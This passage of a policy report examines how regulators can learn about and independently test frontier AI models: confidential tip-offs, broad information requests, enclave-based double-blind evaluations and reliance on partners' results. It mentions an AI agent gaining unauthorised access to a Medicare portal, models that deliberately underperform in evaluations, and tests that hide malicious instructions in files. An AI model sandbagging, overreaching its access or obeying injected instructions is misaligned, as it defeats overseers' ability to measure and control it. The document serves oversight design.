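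A joint demand would carry more weight than two separate ones, and a developer would find it harder to satisfy one government and ignore the other. But it would not create a legal duty. The two governments would have to do that by making disclosure of unreleased models a condition of selling released ones.

American audit inspectors showed that market access can work in this way in finance, where companies wanted American investors rather than European customers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade it could not fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, because the Chinese authorities restricted access to the auditors' papers. In December 2020 Congress passed a law barring a company's shares from trading in the United States if the oversight board could not inspect its auditor for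 three years in a row.

China signed an agreement with the board in August 2022. More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose the audits themselves and could see the complete papers. The board announced in December that it had obtained full access for the first time, and it later reported significant deficiencies in seven of the eight.

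The threat worked because well over 100 Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings by a known date. Europe could make a similar threat to American developers, but it would risk more in return. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A developer might also withhold its best models from Europe, and European hospitals and banks would then lose a tool for finding their own security flaws.

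### Questions that reveal the source

A regulator can expose an ally as its source by asking a developer about something the ally shared in secret. Suppose the AI Office writes only to Heron's developer and asks whether Heron has ever broken into a copy of a bank's payment system. The developer knows that CAISI ran that test and will conclude that CAISI told the office about it. The act makes this harder to avoid because Article 91 requires the office to state the purpose of its request and the information it wants. When the office requests access to a model, Article 92 also requires it to give reasons.

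The office can reduce the risk by sending the same broad request to every developer. The size of the effect depends on how much likelier the office is to send a request when it has a tip. Suppose Heron's developer starts out believing that there is a 10% chance that CAISI has told the office about the test. It thinks the office would send the pointed question with a probability of 80% if it had the tip, and 1% if it did not. After receiving the question, the developer should put the chance that CAISI talked at:

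0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

The same calculation works for other requests. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Request | Chance of sending it with the tip | Chance without the tip | Developer's estimate that CAISI talked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed question to Heron's developer | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| Broad request to every developer, sent when something prompts it | 80% | 30% | 23% |
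| The same broad request, sent every quarter | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An occasional broad request still reveals something, because the developer may wonder why it came this month. The office should therefore send broad requests every quarter, starting before it has any secret to protect, so that the developer can infer nothing from their timing.

Each request must also be specific enough to bring out the fact. If asked to describe its approach to cyber risk, a developer would send a long policy document. The office could instead ask every developer to list each test in the past three months in which a model broke into a copy of a system used in banking, health care, energy or government. Developers would have to give the number of attempts and successes and describe the safeguards that were running. If Heron's developer ran the payment system test itself, a truthful answer would have to include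 it. If only CAISI ran the test, the developer may reply that American secrecy rules or its agreement with CAISI forbid it to share the result.

Once the developer has disclosed the test, the office can ask detailed questions about it, because the developer's reply explains the office's interest. If the reply omits the test, the office can ask several developers for their full test records, including Heron's, or evaluate Heron with the developer's logging switched off. If it can do neither, it may have to ask CAISI for permission to ask the developer about the test directly.

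The Commission has sent broad requests before. In January 2024 it sent questions to 17 technology companies at once under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). In 2026 it moved from general questions in August to specific ones for OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission had little to conceal in that case, because both companies had already made the incidents public. The main drawback of broad requests is the work of reading the answers, which is considerable for a unit of 36 people.

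### Facts that developers report late or do not know

Through an information request, a regulator can learn only what the developer knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not become aware of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions this among other cases in connection with OpenAI's agents.

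The government therefore heard about the access at least 72 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found out, because the deadline starts when the developer notices the breach. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. If the Medicare access had fallen under that rule, even a discovery on 31 August would have required a report by 5 September.

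In July, a regulator could have asked OpenAI about the portal and received an honest denial. So a developer's denial should not persuade a regulator that an ally's warning was wrong. The regulator should ask which records the developer searched, for what period, and whether the developer could have detected the behaviour at all. In the Medicare case there was another independent source, because a government can examine its own computer logs without anyone's permission. It needs some idea of what to look for, which an ally's warning can supply.

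Europe's experience with company reports is mixed. Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard. In November, Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reported that she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

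### Why secret evidence can fail in court

If a regulator acts on the ally's report alone and the developer goes to court, the court may overturn the decision. The leading European case is the Court of Justice's judgment of 18 July 2013 on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU later gave him a summary of the committee's reasons but never obtained the evidence behind it.

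The court held that judges must check whether such a decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The authority has to show that its reasons are well founded, and the person affected does not have to disprove them. The authority need not produce everything it holds, but what it produces must support its reasons. If it cannot produce the evidence, the judges decide on what they have. In Kadi's case they found one allegation too vague and no evidence to support the others, so he won.

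Under the judgment, an authority cannot refuse to show the judges its evidence because it is confidential, but they can agree to withhold parts of it from the other side, for example by giving a summary. This is little help to a regulator whose ally has forbidden it to show the report to anyone, including judges. One detailed and proven reason can also be enough to uphold a decision when the others fail. If the AI Office restricted Heron because of both CAISI's report and its own evaluation, the evaluation could be enough to uphold the decision.

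Kadi was an individual whose assets the EU had frozen for years, and a court might be less demanding about a restriction on one of a large company's products. But a developer facing a fine also has rights of defence. The European Commission's implementing regulation entitles the developer to every document cited in the preliminary findings, apart from confidential passages. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, under strict terms.

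The regulation excludes confidential information from "other competent authorities", a term that may cover a foreign regulator but less clearly covers a testing institute. It also provides that anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the company may gain access to them. An ally that reads this provision will probably want its report kept out of the file.

The office should keep an honest internal record of where each lead came from, even if it never cites the ally. Otherwise it could slip into a practice that Reuters exposed in 2013. A unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had passed tips to police and told them to conceal where the investigation had begun, so defendants and judges could not question evidence they did not know existed. If a court asks the AI Office why it looked at Heron, the office can say that it cannot disclose the reason,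 but it must not give a false one.

### Governments without such a law

Most governments cannot compel a frontier developer to answer, but they can ask. Companies sometimes have their own reasons to cooperate, as OpenAI did when it offered the European Commission access to its cyber model in May 2026. In the same period, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU's access to Anthropic's model was in doubt. A small government has less to offer a company and cannot count on an offer like OpenAI's.

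It does have other ways to get at the facts.

| Basis for asking | What the government can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's consent | Copies of documents it has already prepared for the AI Office | The developer can refuse or choose what to send |
| A contract to supply the government | Incident notices, test results and audit rights | Covers what the government buys, on terms the developer accepts |
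| Banking, health or energy regulation | What regulated companies know about the models they use | These companies may know little about how the model works |
| Data protection law | How the developer handled personal data, and details of any breach | Does not reach capabilities that involve no personal data |
| Control of its own systems | Server logs and records of attacks | Shows what happened, but not always which model did it |

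Copies of the developer's European documents are probably the easiest to get. Canada or Australia could ask OpenAI for the answers it gave the Commission in November. The AI Office might need the company's agreement to pass them on, but nothing in the AI Act stops OpenAI from sending its own answers to anyone. The company would have done most of the work already, so it would struggle to justify a refusal on grounds of cost.

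Contracts are more reliable because a court can enforce them. A health ministry that buys a model could require the developer to report within five days any incident involving that model or a closely related one. It could also reserve the right to see test results before each major update. A government that buys jointly with its neighbours has more bargaining power, and it should ask for these terms before it depends on the product.

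Governments can also use what developers must publish in other jurisdictions. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. Regulators in any country can read these documents, and no ally can attach conditions to their use. The documents may not mention the capability that the ally warned about, but the regulator can ask the developer about anything they do mention without revealing the warning.

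## How can a model be tested without the regulator seeing it?

A developer's own documents give a regulator useful evidence, but they describe tests that the developer designed and ran. To test the model independently, the regulator has to use its own questions, and the model is usually on servers in another country. The developer will not want to send the model abroad, and the regulator has good reason not to show the developer its questions.

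The developer wants to protect the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a growing number of official and company statements describe weight security as a matter of national security.

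The regulator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Hiding the test also stops the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, from guessing that CAISI tipped off the AI Office.

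The regulator needs to know that the developer supplied the right model, that the regulator's test was the one used, that it was run honestly, and that nobody altered the result. Ordinary online access gives little assurance of this, because the regulator cannot tell which model answered. The developer can also read every prompt. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts or switch models, but the regulator has to trust the developer to comply.

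### Commitments, enclaves and attestations

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that a file's owner publishes in advance. The owner usually makes it with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters with SHA-256, a common choice). Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. If Heron's developer publishes the fingerprint on Monday and substitutes another file on Friday, the fingerprints will differ.

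Someone still has to run the model where neither side can interfere. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

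An attestation is a statement signed by the hardware, identifying which program ran on which data. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs all the fingerprints together.

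Those fingerprints mean little unless the regulator knows which program produced them. The program's authors therefore publish its source code and arrange the build so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. The regulator, or an expert it trusts, can then compile the program and compare fingerprints. If the authors secretly substituted another program, one honest person can expose them by publishing the mismatch.

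The regulator still has to trust the chip manufacturer, because the lowest layers of a chip's software are closed and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. In their trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud. The design is meant to withstand a dishonest operator, but a regulator would do better to use a cloud company with no stake in the model's score.

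### One test, step by step

Suppose the AI Office wants to know how often Heron, with its safeguards on, writes working attack code on request. The office prepares 150 prompts and a program that marks the answers. The procedure below follows the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), except that both sides also publish commitments before the test.

| Step | Who learns what | Cheat it blocks |
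|---|---|---|
| Both sides compile the enclave's program from public source code | Both know what the program will do | A program that secretly copies out the weights or prompts |
| The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the office publishes one to its test | Everyone sees two fingerprints, but not the files | Swapping the model, or changing the test after seeing the score |
| The enclave starts and attests to its program and a new encryption key | Both know that a genuine chip is running the agreed program | A fake enclave, or an old attestation used again |
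| Each side encrypts its file and sends it to the enclave | The developer cannot read the test, the office cannot read the weights, and the cloud company can read neither | Training on the test, or stealing the model |
| The enclave checks both files against the commitments, runs all 150 prompts and marks the answers | Nobody outside sees the run | Using another file, or leaving out bad answers |
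| The enclave signs the two fingerprints and the score, then shuts down | The office learns the score, as does the developer if they agreed to this | Editing the score |

The office adds a long random number to its test file before taking the fingerprint, so the developer cannot guess likely prompts and check them against the fingerprint. In the third step, the office also sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its signed statement so that the developer cannot reuse a statement from an earlier session. Only this enclave can open files encrypted with the new key.

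The AI Office then checks the chip's signature and compares the fingerprints. This gives it a signed statement that a file with Heron's published fingerprint wrote attack code in 4 of 150 cases. Allies can't restrict the use of this evidence because none of them supplied it. If the developer disputes the score in court, the office can show the judge its prompts, and the commitment proves that it did not change them afterwards. Once it has disclosed the prompts, it will need new ones for its next test.

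The developer may also want to hide part of the code that runs its model. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets either side black out secret passages. The enclave then checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Trask and colleagues argue that this works because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as addition, that reveal nothing by themselves. The check protects the prompts, but hidden code could still change an answer. The office should therefore ask the developer to hide as little code as possible.

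### How many prompts a hidden test needs

The number of prompts determines how rare a fault the test can find. If a fault appears in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 2% of cases and a test of 150 trials:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048

The test therefore has about a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Rarer faults need many more trials.

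| How often the fault appears | Chance that 150 trials show it | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

A test of 150 prompts in which the fault never appears is good evidence that it occurs in fewer than 2% of cases. For a model with millions of users, a rate below 2% could still mean thousands of harmful answers a day. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the office writes one prompt and makes 149 slight variations of it, the trials are far from independent, so the office learns much less than the table suggests.

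If the marking program recognises only half of the harmful answers, the chance of finding a 2% fault drops from 95% to 78%.

The calculation is valid only if the prompts stay hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train Heron to refuse those 150 without fixing the fault for other users. The office can also test the next version with hidden prompts and compare the scores.

The developer could also repeat the test and publish only its best result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that tried 27 private variants of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. If Heron's developer ran 27 separate tests, each with 150 new trials, and a fault appeared in 2% of cases, the chance of at least one clean test would be 1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁷, or about 74%. The office can prevent this by requiring its approval for every run. A public log of each run's start and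 result would let others notice a missing score.

### What has run so far

The first practical trial that OpenMined knows of, in 2024, involved staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The model stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and the dataset for the institute's secret tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing and approving the code took most of the rest.

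OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed the main milestone because neither side had a real secret at stake. Developers also guard a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, and the trial did not hide it.

Schnabl and colleagues measured how fast a model runs during testing in a less powerful kind of enclave, which uses ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI models normally run on. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave.

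This set-up cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the GPU even without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled that. The test would still be affordable. If each of the AI Office's 150 prompts produced a 200-token answer, it would take about four and a half hours and cost $1.74.

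Compression was a more serious drawback because it changed the model being tested. The compressed version in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The protocol can prove that one file is a compressed copy of another, but a regulator would still be testing the compressed version.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which largely solves the problem of size. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight of them. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written by staff of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, reports that the protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for running a model across several GPUs as a limitation.

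The first published trial in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect took place in August 2026. AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts to look for harmful content specific to Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither tester could see the model's weights, according to OpenMined.

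| Trial | Model | Secrets at stake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | None, since both sides used public stand-ins | 28 minutes, mostly spent agreeing on the code |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | None | 48 times the price of a GPU without an enclave |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | The weights were already public | 6.7% slower |
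| Google with AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Weights and prompts | Under 5% slower, according to Nvidia's earlier figure for its chips |

The Singapore test is the closest precedent for a foreign regulator, because a government body measured an American company's secret model and neither side revealed its secrets to the other. It is a modest precedent, because Flash Lite, which the participants call "frontier-class", is the light version of an older generation, and the UK institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October. None of the four trials ran a secret test on the secret weights of a frontier model. Judging by GLM-5.1, the hardware could probably cope, so the main obstacle may now be persuading a developer to agree.

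*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's own account of the trial, suggests that the method will be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. Google has an interest in presenting the trial as a success, and it sells the cloud service that hosted it. But it has shown that its lawyers and security staff can approve such a test, which makes it harder for a competitor to claim that approval is impossible.

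Researchers have used similar software to study other private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project by the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. The project let outside researchers analyze records of what people watched on the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the records themselves. It is only a comparison, since the researchers were not testing a model's abilities.

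### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A regulator that distrusts the chip manufacturer could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true but reveals nothing else about the data behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score. If *c* is the published commitment, the developer proves that it knows weights *w* for which:

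hash(*w*) = *c*, and model(*w*, *xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* for every prompt *xᵢ* and answer *yᵢ*

To let the regulator test a model without seeing it, the developer's software turns each step of the model's calculation into an equation and combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the developer cheated in even one step, a check at a point drawn at random from an enormous range would almost certainly reveal it. The regulator can make this check quickly, without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights.

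Producing the proof is much harder. A model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so the AI Office's 30,000 tokens would need about 480 trillion. Schnabl and colleagues describe this kind of proof as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave. If, for illustration, the proof took 1,000 times as long as running the model on their GPU, a test of two and a half minutes would last 41 hours.

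South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real models and say that it can work for any standard neural network, though the computing power needed varies by model. It may still be impractical for a frontier model today. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

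The regulator could reduce the work by demanding proof for only some answers. The developer would first commit to all 150 answers, and the regulator would then pick 29 at random. If the developer had faked 15 answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. But Heron gave only four harmful answers, and a developer that replaced just those four would escape detection 42% of the time. Sampling therefore saves the most work when the developer would have to fake many answers to hide the problem.

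South and colleagues' proofs also use public prompts. If the regulator publishes the prompts only after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't train on them beforehand, but the regulator can use them only once. An enclave is better for a regulator that wants to keep its test secret. Proofs are more promising for small parts of a system, such as a filter that screens users' prompts.

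### How much access each kind of test needs

The AI Office's test of Heron needs only prompts and answers, but some questions require examining the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three kinds. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads answers. With grey-box access, the tester also gets limited information about the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. With white-box access, the tester can fully examine and change those workings.

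| What the regulator wants to know | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the public version give harmful answers? | Black-box |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Black-box, but to a version without safety training or filters |
| How likely is one particular rare answer? | Grey-box, to see the probability of each possible next token |
| Could someone make the model dangerous by retraining it? | Grey-box, to retrain it on the tester's own data |
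| Does the model have abilities that it does not show in ordinary tests? | White-box, to examine its internal signals and retrain it in unusual ways |

Deeper access can also save work. Suppose Heron answers a question with the single word "yes" 2% of the time. A tester with black-box access needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer once, while one who can see the probabilities can read the 2% after a single attempt. Reading probabilities works less well for attack code, because a harmful program can be written in countless ways.

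Charnock and colleagues set out three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's voluntary code of practice, though the code does not define them this way.

| Level | Access and information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
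| AL2 | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

A score is easy to misread without this information. Heron may refuse to write attack code because it is unable to, or because the developer put a rule against it in the model's standing instructions. At AL1, the regulator would see those instructions. At AL2, it would also learn how the developer ran its own tests, and at AL3 it would get the full internal reports.

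Testers need enough time as well. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Using an enclave does not make a good test quicker to design, and agreeing on code adds more work.

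It may, however, make developers more willing to grant white-box access. Pour Demain used software from the UK institute to copy GLM-5.1's internal signals while the model ran inside the enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclaves' protection slowed the model by 33.4% during copying, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use. The GPU normally records a long series of instructions and replays it for each token, but the copying software works only if the processor sends the instructions one by one. The enclave encrypts this traffic, so each extra message adds delay. Sending instructions one by one without the copying software produced almost the same slowdown, so better software could probably remove much of it.

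Access also creates risks for the developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to map them for the think tank RUSI. Their matrix compares six types of access, from simple prompts to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, with seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the tester sees
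- manipulation of the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test.

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity, which the developer and tester can use to choose protective measures. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, so a regulator should treat the matrix as a starting point for negotiation. It is still useful because a regulator can ask a developer that refuses access which of the seven risks it fears.

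An enclave greatly reduces the risk of theft, and shutting it down ends the tester's access. It does less to stop someone from reconstructing the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who see a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture. For a white-box test, the AI Office and Heron's developer should therefore agree on exactly which measurements may leave the enclave. An enclave also cannot stop the office from learning a way around Heron's safeguards, since the office may have written the successful prompt itself.

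### What an attested score cannot settle

A genuine signature shows that a particular file produced a particular score, but the file may not be the model the regulator is worried about. Heron's developer could commit to a weaker version from the start. If CAISI also tested Heron in an enclave, it could give the AI Office the fingerprint of the version it tested for comparison. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the result, so CAISI may agree to share it even if it will not share the report. If CAISI only sent prompts over the internet, it has no fingerprint to compare.

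The developer may also later release a different model from the one tested. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public version in an enclave as well. That enclave would check the model's fingerprint against that of the audited model and attach an attestation to every answer, so any user could verify which model replied. For a popular product, the developer would have to change how it runs the whole service. Every update to the weights would change the fingerprint and require a new test. The commitment should also cover the filters and standing instructions, because a developer can change a product's behaviour without changing the weights.

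Flaws in the hardware are a more basic problem. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including some that read secrets from indirect signals and others that trick the chip about where its data is stored. Manufacturers can fix some flaws, and a regulator can reject chips with outdated software. Repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers makes the results harder to fake but the weights easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three kinds of chip, independently of the others. The attacker would have about a 0.01% chance of breaking all three, which is necessary to fake every result, but a 14% chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to steal the weights.

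These designs rely on technology from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Amazon, which are all American. A regulator worried about pressure from Washington could reduce this dependence by using a cloud company in a third country, which would remove one American participant.

Many important tests are hard to run inside an enclave. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but judging whether instructions for a biological experiment would work may take an expert. The enclave could send encrypted answers to the regulator's experts, but the attestation would then prove only what the model wrote, and the regulator would have to defend the experts' marks separately. CAISI's test of Heron would also need the copied payment system inside the enclave. The Google and OpenMined trials used prompts and answers and included nothing like that system.

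A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. An enclave would accurately record the misleading score. Prompts that resemble ordinary use make a test harder for the model to recognise. White-box access can also help, because retraining the model or changing its internal signals sometimes reveals abilities that prompts miss. Neither method guarantees that the tester has found everything.

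The Commission can already ask for a model's weights, so it could offer an enclave as a less intrusive alternative. Most regulators, however, need the developer's consent. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and plans to use the results for voluntary standards. Regulators in other countries could ask developers to follow those standards once they exist.

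Export rules may still prevent these tests, since the American directive of June 2026 might have covered even prompts sent to an enclave in Virginia. If such a rule returns, a regulator could apply for a licence that names the enclave, the program and the score the regulator will receive, which is a much narrower request than asking for the model.

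## How far can a regulator rely on a partner's findings?

A regulator that cannot test a frontier model itself often has to use reliance, which means accepting another authority's inspection or test result in place of its own. How confident the regulator can be depends on what the partner offers, which may range from a one-line conclusion to a place for the regulator's staff to work in the partner's laboratory.

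### Degrees of reliance

A bare conclusion that a model can carry out an attack omits how often it succeeded and which version was tested. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute later reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version of the model, finished it in six of ten.

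Suppose the institute had told a foreign regulator only that "the model can do it". The regulator would know that the attack is possible, but not whether the model succeeds once in three attempts or once in 300, how far the failed attempts got, or whether anyone was defending the simulated network. Without those details, it could not tell whether a bank with ordinary defences needs to act the same day or has months.

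| What the regulator does | What it costs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the conclusion | Almost nothing | That the partner believes it |
| Reads the method | A few days of an expert's time, and the partner's consent | Whether the test supports the conclusion, if the testers did what they wrote |
| Repeats a sample | Access to the same version of the model and the same test | Whether other testers get a similar result |
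| Tests jointly | Months of shared planning and staff time | Which differences come from the testers and not from the model |
| Places an observer with the partner | A security-cleared official abroad, and an agreement that lets them in | How the partner works, including tests that never reach a report |

Reading the partner's test method is usually the most useful check for the effort it takes. If the partner will not send the full report, the regulator should at least ask how many attempts the testers allowed, which safeguards were running and what counted as success.

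### What three successes in ten can prove

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview's true rate were about 7%, it would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 such tests. If the rate were about 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times about equally rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

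The two intervals overlap so much that the newer checkpoint may be no better than the older one. Suppose both are equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts. In 31,060 of them the older version gets three or fewer, and in another 31,060 the newer version does. The chance of a gap at least as large as the one the institute saw is therefore:

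(31,060 + 31,060) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37

A partner that told its allies the model had become twice as good would be claiming much more than this evidence supports. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The regulator could try to repeat the test. Ten runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the institute's most advanced cyber test would cost about $500 in computing and take a little over two days. Getting the same version of the model is much harder.

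A small repeat is also better at confirming a finding than at refuting it. If all ten of the regulator's attempts failed, that would not show that the institute was wrong. When three of the two testers' 20 attempts succeed, all three successes would fall to the same tester by chance 21% of the time. But a single success would show the regulator at first hand that the model can complete the attack.

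### What institutes found when they tested together

The AI security institutes have run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and the summer of 2025. Their first lesson, in a pilot report that both Singapore AISI and NIST published, was that small differences in method can greatly affect results. A regulator could therefore receive different scores for the same model from two competent partners.

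The third exercise tested agents. Three members, the AI Office and the British and Australian institutes, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text a model could produce in each attempt led to almost no extra successes. But when the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, was raised, one of the two models became less accurate while the other hardly changed. Nobody could have known beforehand which model would be sensitive to temperature, so a partner's report should list every setting, including those that look unimportant.

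Faults in the test environment may have hidden some of the models' ability. The two models ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed 70 of 100 tasks and ran into bugs on 40% of those, the bugs would have affected 28 tasks. Had it otherwise solved all 28, it would have scored 58% instead of 30%. That is the worst case, since the institutes found that the tasks were still solvable by other means. A regulator told that a model failed should ask whether anyone read the transcripts to find out why.

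Another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as judges, and people then marked the same answers. One judge disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the people. If a model really passed 40% of its tests and all of the first judge's disagreements with the human markers favoured the model, that judge's marks would give a pass rate of 63%. A partner should therefore disclose whether people or software marked the answers.

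A regulator needs to know what a partner counted as a failure. In some tasks in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers gave the model a harmless request and hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. The model failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction, but also if it refused the harmless request outright. A minister who heard that a model had failed 60% of safety tests might think it did harm each time, when some of those failures were excessive caution.

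The exercise used few models and small sets of tasks, and the institutes' main aim was to improve their methods, more than to measure the models. The cyber tests also used open models and public tasks, so those testers had no secrets to protect from one another. The exercise shows that institutes can find one another's mistakes when the models and tasks are open, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so with an unreleased American model and classified tests.

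### How medicines agencies came to accept each other's inspections

Medicines regulators have solved a similar problem, though only for factories. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never put that part of the agreement fully into effect. Both kept sending inspectors across the Atlantic, sometimes to factories the other had recently inspected.

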